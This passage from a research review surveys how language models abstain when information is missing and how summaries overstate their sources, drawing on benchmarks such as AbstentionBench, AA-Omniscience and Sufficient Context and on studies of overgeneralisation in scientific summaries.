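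Caveats, requests for details and partial answers counted as abstention, as did "I don't know". Even with this broad definition, results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstention on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion weights as with 8 billion. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

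Questions with a false premise were among the harder ones. An example is "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", when she won only two. Any year would be wrong, and "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected. The model needs to reject the premise, and the familiar name may make that less likely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise, so a name that suppresses them might suppress the correction too. The Anthropic researchers didn't test this.

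Some false-premise failures are debatable. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, many key figures in the Labour party did not return to the Scottish Parliament, according to the passage, and the question was which party had many key figures who did return. The small model Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This counts as a failure to abstain, but a reader might well take it as a correction, although it overstates the passage by dropping "many".

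Newer models still differ widely in how well they handle missing information, as Şenol and colleagues' 2026 test showed.

### Does reasoning help?

Training a model to reason through a problem before answering can make it less likely to abstain when information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps most.

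For some of these tests, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the information needed to solve a problem and left only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing figures and used them to reach an answer. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining to answer when it should. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

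The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A reader who sees only the answer therefore gets a more confident reply than the reasoning justifies.

Training that rewards checkable answers is a likely cause of invented answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The model mostly got better at declining to answer when it should in the earlier stages, but got worse after the last one, which rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems and similar tasks. If every training problem has a solution, a model gets no practice at declining to answer.

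Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to abstain, with few additional inappropriate refusals. Developers can add such an instruction without retraining the model, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

A model may also lack the answer to a question that has one. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this case with 6,000 difficult questions about law, health, software and other professional subjects, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if confident. A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

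The best-known result is the "hallucination rate":

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)**

This formula excludes correct answers. It measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were partly correct answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which gives 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate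 could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

The difference is just as clear when we compare models:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

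Claude 4.5 Haiku has a much lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions. Haiku often abstained, and Fable 5.1 usually had the right answer. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is probably greater than the table shows.

A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model becoming much less reliable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, and correct answers rose by nearly the same amount. The newer model attempted more questions, and the additional correct and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score.

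At the other extreme, two versions of Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of 4%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. A low rate suggests that a model seldom invents answers, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer. In 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of 0 would have ranked it fourth out of 36.

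We need the last column of the table to connect wrong answers to the people they affect. The hallucination rate is more useful to someone asking about an obscure subject, where the model is less likely to have the right answer. Neither figure measures the error rate in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers.

In the current results, more reasoning effort doesn't seem to make the model invent more answers. At the three highest effort settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 78% and then 79%, while its wrong answers stay at 12% or 13%. These questions all have answers, though, unlike those in *AbstentionBench*.

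The figures for Claude Fable models include answers from another model that takes over some questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in the June test of Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The results therefore describe the service a customer gets, which is not quite the same as the model alone.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The evidence so far suggests that many models could abstain more often than they do. Developers can train them to do so by including abstention in the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know".

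With p again as the chance that an answer is right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when:

**p > (1 + r) ÷ 2**

With r at 0.3, a model should answer only if it is at least 65% likely to be right. Jha and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained the models separately at each reward:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
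|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | above 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | above 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | above 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | above 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining at a reward of −0.5, and neither model ever abstained at that reward.

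Granite stopped answering altogether because it could earn more by abstaining. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right and 53% wrong, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 points per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. Qwen started with 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn 0.35, slightly more than abstaining. The same reward can therefore make one model suitably cautious and lead a weaker one to abstain from every question.

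For Qwen, training with the highest reward cut wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The model abstained on 41% of the questions, and the drop in correct answers suggests that it could have answered about half of those correctly. Of the answers it still gave, about 82% were correct, up from 67.5%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A reader who can easily look elsewhere may prefer the cautious version, while one with no other source may not.

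These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions. The multiple-choice format also makes it easy to abstain, since "I don't know" is one of the options.

Rewarding abstention did not change how often Granite abstained on mathematics problems with no listed options. It almost never wrote "I don't know", so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues solved this by first training it on example answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After further training with rewards, it abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong.

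But the version without those examples had become better at mathematics, getting 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong. The cautious version gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems but also 31 fewer right ones, so it would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did almost four times as much harm as a right one did good.

### When models refuse too much

Some models already abstain often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other subjects from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on nearly a third of the subjects and Gemma 2 9B on only about 3%. Llama therefore invented answers for about half as many subjects as Gemma (30% against 59%), yet both models described the same share correctly, 38.8%.

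However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* treats these rates as excessive, although they don't show how many of those questions the models could have answered. It recommends that a model that declines to answer also suggest where the user can find reliable information, as the better museum answer did.

A better way of choosing which questions to refuse could reduce both kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate program to read the activity of the components they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. Refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the proportion of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. Those figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to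 25%, so the program reduced invented answers less than it reduced unnecessary refusals.

The improvement was largest on KUQ, the dataset that requires no supplied text, where correct decisions rose from 71% to 92%. On two datasets that the model was not trained on, the average gain was only 6.9 percentage points, so some of the improvement on the original three probably came from learning what their unanswerable questions looked like.

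## Questions that the supplied documents only partly answer

The documents given to a model may not contain the whole answer. The visitor in the museum example asked about closing time, price and parking, but the notice gave only a winter closing time, part of the answer on price and nothing on parking. An assistant that works from a university's admissions pages or a company's help files has the same problem when someone asks about something those documents leave out. The model should answer the parts that the documents cover and abstain on the rest.

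### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that much later work uses. The context, meaning whatever text the model receives along with the question, is **sufficient** if it supports a plausible answer and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born.

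A document can be relevant to a question but not contain enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what causes a 404 error is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. A page saying that the room was at CERN would be sufficient even if the story were untrue, because the paper's definition of sufficiency doesn't require the documents to be correct.

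A small detail can determine whether a text is sufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

The definition doesn't allow for partial sufficiency, so for the visitor's three-part question, the museum notice would count as insufficient, and so would a page about a different museum. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instead uses a graded measure, the probability that a particular model answers correctly with the documents it has. The same documents can then be sufficient for one model but not for another that learned less about the subject in training. This measure helps a developer decide whether the model should answer or search again, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the answer came from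 the documents.

### Errors and abstentions when documents fall short

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult questions and their accompanying documents. The context was insufficient for 45% of them, or about 52 questions. The models, all from 2024, gave these results:

| Model | Insufficient context: correct | Insufficient context: abstained | Insufficient context: wrong | Sufficient context: wrong |
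|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the documents contained the answer, but it was wrong on more than a third of the questions when the documents did not. GPT-4o's error rate was about the same in both cases. There were so few questions that one answer changes a figure by about two percentage points.

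Supplying documents also made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any added context makes a model more confident. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the 10.2% covers all the questions while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient documents, and those questions may have been harder.

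Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too cautious. On three larger sets of questions, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of those with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2–10%.

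In a newer and larger test, by contrast, models abstained more often when given documents. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that a wiki documented only after 31 March 2025, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Without documents, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time on average. With five passages from the wiki as it stood on that date, they did so 56.4% of the time.

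The difference may come from the choice of questions. The old wiki answered none of these 300, so its list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour is a useful hint that copper is missing. Joren and colleagues, however, measured falls in abstention on sets that included many questions the documents did answer.

Letting models request up to two further rounds of retrieval undid some of the benefit. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a passage about Magma Cubes in a later search and based its answer on that. Larger and more recent models were no better at abstaining.

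Some models treated missing information as evidence that the thing did not exist. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, but the correct figure was 4. A model could easily make the same kind of unsupported inference from the museum notice by answering "there is no parking" when the notice doesn't mention parking.

### Scoring each part separately

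These tests give each question a single score, which hides cases where a reply gets one part right and invents another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot that scores each part of a question separately. Its five scenarios concern UK immigration, international education and software tools, and each has a three-part question. In one, a prospective student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the university requires and whether a 70% average is enough.

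Each scenario has six versions of the reference material. Three cover one part each, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers everything. This makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times under each set of instructions, giving 150 replies per model per set.

Mohammadi designed the incomplete versions to contain **inference traps**, which are conclusions that the material seems to support but doesn't. In one case, the material states that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main visa holder. It doesn't state what that entitlement is. A model can easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family, but the material is equally consistent with charges for everyone.

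A language model acting as judge then gave each part one of six verdicts:

| Does the material cover this part? | What the reply does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers from the material alone | Correct answer |
| Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim |
| Yes | Does not answer | Unnecessary withholding |
| No | Makes no claim | Correct withholding |
| No | Makes a claim | Unsupported claim |
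| Either | Declines on safety or policy grounds | Refusal |

A hedge does not cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" would count as an unsupported claim. An addition that is true but not in the documents also counts, as under the stricter rule in *FaithBench*. The scheme is lenient in one respect, because a reply passes if it silently skips a part of the question that the documents don't cover. A visitor who gets no answer about parking may not realise that the notice didn't mention it.

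### The effect of a short instruction

Mohammadi first told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the text was their reference material. A second run added the instruction "Answer only from the reference material above" and asked the models to say when the material did not cover something.

| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
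|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (share of uncovered parts) | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answers plus claims (share of covered parts) | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding (share of covered parts) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The instruction nearly eliminated gap filling, so the high rates without it reflect what the models do when a developer supplies documents without explaining how to use them, not an inability to keep to the documents. The pilot checked replies only against the reference material, so some of the extra claims may have been true. In immigration advice, though, a rule the model learned in training may have changed since, and the reader can't tell which sentences came from the supplied text.

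Llama became somewhat too cautious, withholding 7% of the answers it could have given. This problem can be worse in other settings. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests more than 30 model variants by having each either answer or give a specific code for refusing. When Thakur and colleagues tried its prompt, which limits models to the supplied documents, the models declined many questions that were answerable from the wiki.

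The pilot is too small to give reliable rates for assistants in general. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the human labels. The 71% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 86%, and Haiku's rate varied from 40% in the scenario about family rights to 97% in the one about automating job applications. Both models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Haiku scored almost perfectly when given the instruction, so these cases are probably too easy to show differences between stronger models.

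### Answers that strengthen the material

With the instruction in place, the models rarely introduced new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated something in the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", which could lead an applicant with 6.0 to rule out a programme that would accept them, or one with 6.5 to apply for a programme that requires 7.

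Many of these errors came from reducing a qualified statement to a yes or no. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but when asked whether the sites' terms allowed them, the model simply answered "No". According to another passage, applying on someone else's behalf requires a lawful basis, "such as consent or a contract", but the model answered that explicit consent was required.

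Telling a model to stay within the material may do little to prevent this error, because each answer starts from something in the material. The museum reply made the same error when it turned "most exhibitions are free" into "entry is free", and summaries often do it too. A reader who checks the source will find the figure 6.5 there and may not notice that "most" is missing from the answer.

### Whether a model can judge these errors

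Judging whether an answer slightly overstates its source is much harder than judging whether a reply answers or abstains, which is fairly easy. In the Minecraft test, the model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies.

Mohammadi checked his judge by labelling three samples of ten replies, each sample containing 30 parts, without seeing its verdicts. In the first round, before he added the verdict "answer plus claim", his labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). In the second round, after he added it, they matched on 18 parts, with a kappa of 0.45. In the third round, which used clearer rules and replies produced under the added instruction, they matched on 20 parts, with a kappa of 0.52.

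The human labels also contained errors. Mohammadi was wrong in five of the twelve disagreements in the second round. In the third, the judge missed three strengthened claims, and Mohammadi wrongly flagged three close paraphrases.

The default judge was Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the two models under test. Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same replies:

| Replies from | Answers plus claims: Haiku judge / Sonnet judge | Unsupported claims: Haiku judge / Sonnet judge | All parts correct: Haiku judge / Sonnet judge |
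|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 25% / 56% | 71% / 85% | 54% / 30% |
| Llama, no instruction | 26% / 41% | 90% / 93% | 44% / 32% |
| Haiku, with instruction | 2% / 17% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 90% |
| Llama, with instruction | 8% / 19% | 6% / 9% | 87% / 81% |

The instruction clearly helps under either judge, but it is unclear which model does better. Without the instruction, Haiku led Llama by 10 percentage points when Haiku judged the replies, but trailed by 2 points, well within the margin of error, when Sonnet judged them. The rate of strengthened answers is also very uncertain, and for Haiku with the instruction it could be 2% or 17% depending on the judge.

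Changing the judge raised Haiku's count of added claims more than Llama's, so Haiku may have favoured its own replies. But the two models' different writing styles could also explain this, and both judges come from Anthropic. Mohammadi also cites evidence of a wider problem from outside this pilot, a 2026 evaluation by Norman, Rivera and Hughes in which the ranking of 21 model judges changed from one benchmark to another.

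A standard automatic measure, RAGAS faithfulness, did worse. It is the share of statements in a reply that the context supports. Suppose a reply says that the museum closes at 17:00 in winter, that most exhibitions are free and that the notice gives no information about parking. If the measure counts the last statement as unsupported, the reply scores 2/3. A reply that instead ended with "parking costs £5" would get the same score.

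RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 hand-labelled replies from the pilot, including the five that Mohammadi considered free of unsupported claims. It treated advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. It agreed with him on 15 of the 20 replies, the same number as a program that flags every reply. The measure does what its designers intended, but it is a poor choice when the documents are incomplete and a good reply has to say so.

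### Missing and misleading evidence

Telling a model to stay within the supplied material offers little protection when that material is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. In one set, the answer was missing. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one, for example changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and placed that passage among four that did not contain the answer.

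Setiawan told the models in every prompt to use only the supplied passages. When also told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answers were missing, but 41.6% of the questions with a misleading passage, down from 58.2% without the extra instruction. Of those answers to questions with a misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

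When the passages were good, the instruction also reduced the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly under half of the lost answers had been correct.

It seems harsh to count every misleading case as a failure to abstain. The altered passage meets the definition of sufficient context above, and a model that repeats it is faithful to the material. The models also had little chance of spotting the error, since they could answer only 12% of these questions correctly from memory. A web page that was once accurate but is now out of date creates much the same problem.

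In Setiawan's test, no other passage contradicted the false one. Contradictions should make models more careful, but Mohammadi reports that Zhang and Wu's 2026 Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. The benchmark grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader could still infer the answer.

Comparing the answer with the model's own memory catches more errors but also loses many correct answers. Setiawan had each model answer once with the passages and once without, and abstain if the two answers disagreed and it was reasonably confident in the one from memory. This cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but the models also abstained on about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. A variant that used a separate program to look for contradictions lost 31%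 of those correct answers, but it failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

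## Inferences stated as facts in summaries

A summary can contain claims that its source doesn't support, even when the source is correct and covers everything the reader asked about. Often the summary's wording differs from the source's by only a word or two.

### Ways a summary strengthens its source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared model-written summaries of research papers with the papers themselves. In several of their examples, the summary makes only a small change to the original.

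The simplest change is to drop a qualifier. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial tested two doses and found no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. Its summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and added "safe", which was not in the original conclusion.

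A summary may also extend a finding to people outside the study. In an experiment on climate disinformation, exposure had "strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that such exposure "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", where "individuals" could mean anyone.

A summary can turn a correlation into a cause by changing one verb. In one study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o summarised this as "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". This implies that changing a habit will reduce the risk, whereas the original wording leaves open whether the women with healthier habits differed in other ways, such as income, that could explain the result.

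A change of tense can make one study's result read like a general truth. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which suggests that the result applies to every coffee drinker.

Models sometimes give advice in their summaries. One paper reported that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

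When summarising a conversation, a model may state a relationship between the speakers that nobody mentioned. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives an example in which Peyton has been asking Cameron for a video game. Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. She may be, but people also call their partners "honey".

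Finally, a summary can state an attributed opinion as fact. A news article used in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports the fighter Conor McGregor's claim that he was more motivated than his opponent, José Aldo. A summary that read "Aldo is less motivated than McGregor" would present McGregor's claim as the reporter's finding.

A sentence can combine several of these changes. The sentence about healthy lifestyle choices changes both the tense and the verb, and Peters and Chin-Yee list it as a change of tense because their scheme has no category for causes.

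### How often summaries of research generalise

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*, and half of the abstracts were medical.

They called a conclusion "generalised" if it did any of three things: described a whole category of people or things without a word such as "many", reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how often the abstracts and the summaries contained such conclusions. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained them more often in almost every case:

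| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

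The difference from the abstracts was statistically significant for six of the ten models, all except the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

Telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3 times). The odds rose for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they haven't tested this. Or the prompt may have been too vague. "The drug is effective" isn't obviously inaccurate, so a model could follow the instruction and still leave out the 26 weeks.

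More specific instructions seem to work better. Illingworth describes a 2026 study of six models and 100 peer-reviewed articles in which added instructions could reduce causal overclaims. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their software ask for results in the past tense. They also found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but most people use chatbots through websites or apps that don't let them change this setting.

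The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'.

"Five times the odds" is easily misread as "five times as often". If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. Five times that is 1.25, which corresponds to about 56% of summaries, less than three times the experts' rate. The human writers were also unusually careful. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so a comparison with press releases might have made the models look better.

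### What should count as an overgeneralisation?

The main dispute about these figures is over the standard used to judge the summaries. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the standard is the abstract's wording, so any change that broadens it counts against the model. In one published example, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, where the paper has "was associated". Few readers would make a different decision because of that change of tense, but the same count includes the dulaglutide summary, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trial.

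The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence that models broaden what they summarise than of how many readers they mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether other evidence justified a broader conclusion, and they accept that some generalisations are useful. Peters also says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that the differences are often subtle. He and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the text's own conclusion. How much a broader conclusion matters depends on what the reader wants, as it does with true additions to a summary.

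A language model with access only to a paper's abstract could summarise it perfectly and still give readers more confidence than the full paper supports, because the abstract may itself overstate the findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each paper stated its main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion.

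### Why models overstate

Compression is an obvious reason for dropping a qualifier, since the qualifier takes up space and the sentence usually still reads well without it. The most extreme compression is to a single word, as when a model in Mohammadi's pilot turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No". But the *Journal Watch* writers also had to shorten long articles, and they kept the limits in, so compression doesn't force a writer to drop a qualifier instead of something less important.

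Some models may state inferences as facts partly because they favour direct statements. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked laypeople, experts, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. The options were that a treatment "is", "was" or "might be" effective, or that "this study suggests" it is effective. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose "is". ChatGPT-5 chose "is" 52% of the time, explaining in one reply that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", so not all models share this preference.

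The survey also asked participants to rate 18 real research conclusions on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of unqualified conclusions about one point higher than laypeople did, and laypeople rated it about 0.2 points higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A model that rates "statins reduce the risk" as well supported may be less likely to add a qualifier. However, a model's survey ratings may not predict how it writes summaries.

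Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that such a preference would come from post-training, because people who rate answers may reward confident, widely applicable ones. The survey gives this idea mixed support. People said they preferred "this study suggests", but across all groups, they rated hedged conclusions slightly less credible than plain ones. Someone comparing two answers quickly may therefore favour the plain one, even if they say they prefer hedging.

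Models also give fewer warnings against inferring a cause from a correlation when the user wants practical advice, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A fully cautious reply says that the evidence is insufficient, names a specific problem such as the lack of a control group, and suggests how to test for a cause. A person deciding whether to take a supplement is therefore less likely to see these warnings than a student asking about research methods, although the person deciding needs them more.

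Background knowledge adds material instead of removing it. In one of Ferracane and colleagues' examples, a speaker plans to vote for "Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". The two names appear together so often in training data that the model adds "Joe" almost automatically, and here the addition is surely right. The same process makes "daughter" a likely word after a conversation about a video game and somebody called "Honey". Models have also been trained on a large amount of scientific writing that overgeneralises, and Peters and Chin-Yee think models may have learned to overgeneralise from it.

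### Conversations and medical information

Links that the source doesn't state are especially common in summaries of conversations, because speakers leave out what they both know. A father talking to his daughter, for example, doesn't state their relationship. The summary has to make sense to an outsider who lacks this knowledge, so the model fills it in.

Ferracane and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers mark unsupported or distorted passages in summaries of everyday dialogues. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one. They then sorted the errors made by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, and compared them with those of BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise:

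| Type of error | GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible inference from indirect evidence | about 38% of errors | 1% of errors |
| Error of logic, such as events in the wrong order | 17% of errors | over 50% of errors |

The percentages are shares of each group's errors, so they show that the typical error had changed, but not that the newer models made 38 times as many such inferences per summary. Careful readers could often spot BART's mistakes, since a summary with its events out of order may not make sense. A summary that calls Peyton a daughter is still coherent, so the error is harder to notice. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so its 23% is weak evidence about current assistants.

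Such inferences matter more in some settings than in others. Ferracane and colleagues contrast a guess about family relationships with a summary of a medical consultation that infers diabetes because the doctor and patient discussed blood sugar. They may have discussed it because the patient had a borderline result or a relative with diabetes. If the inference goes into the notes as a diagnosis, the next doctor cannot tell that nobody diagnosed the patient.

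Summaries of clinical trials show a similar weakness. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of model outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The average score was by far the lowest for unsupported claims, at 1.55, compared with 2.71 for selective reporting. The summaries seldom omitted unfavourable results but often added claims that the trial report didn't support. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims than those for other audiences, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording, but that difference might not appear in a larger study with more annotators.

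### How checkers test for support

Automatic checkers usually begin by splitting a summary into separate claims. They then test whether the source entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. The source may entail the claim, contradict it, or do neither. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* labels the claim "contradicting" in the second case and "fabricated" in the third.

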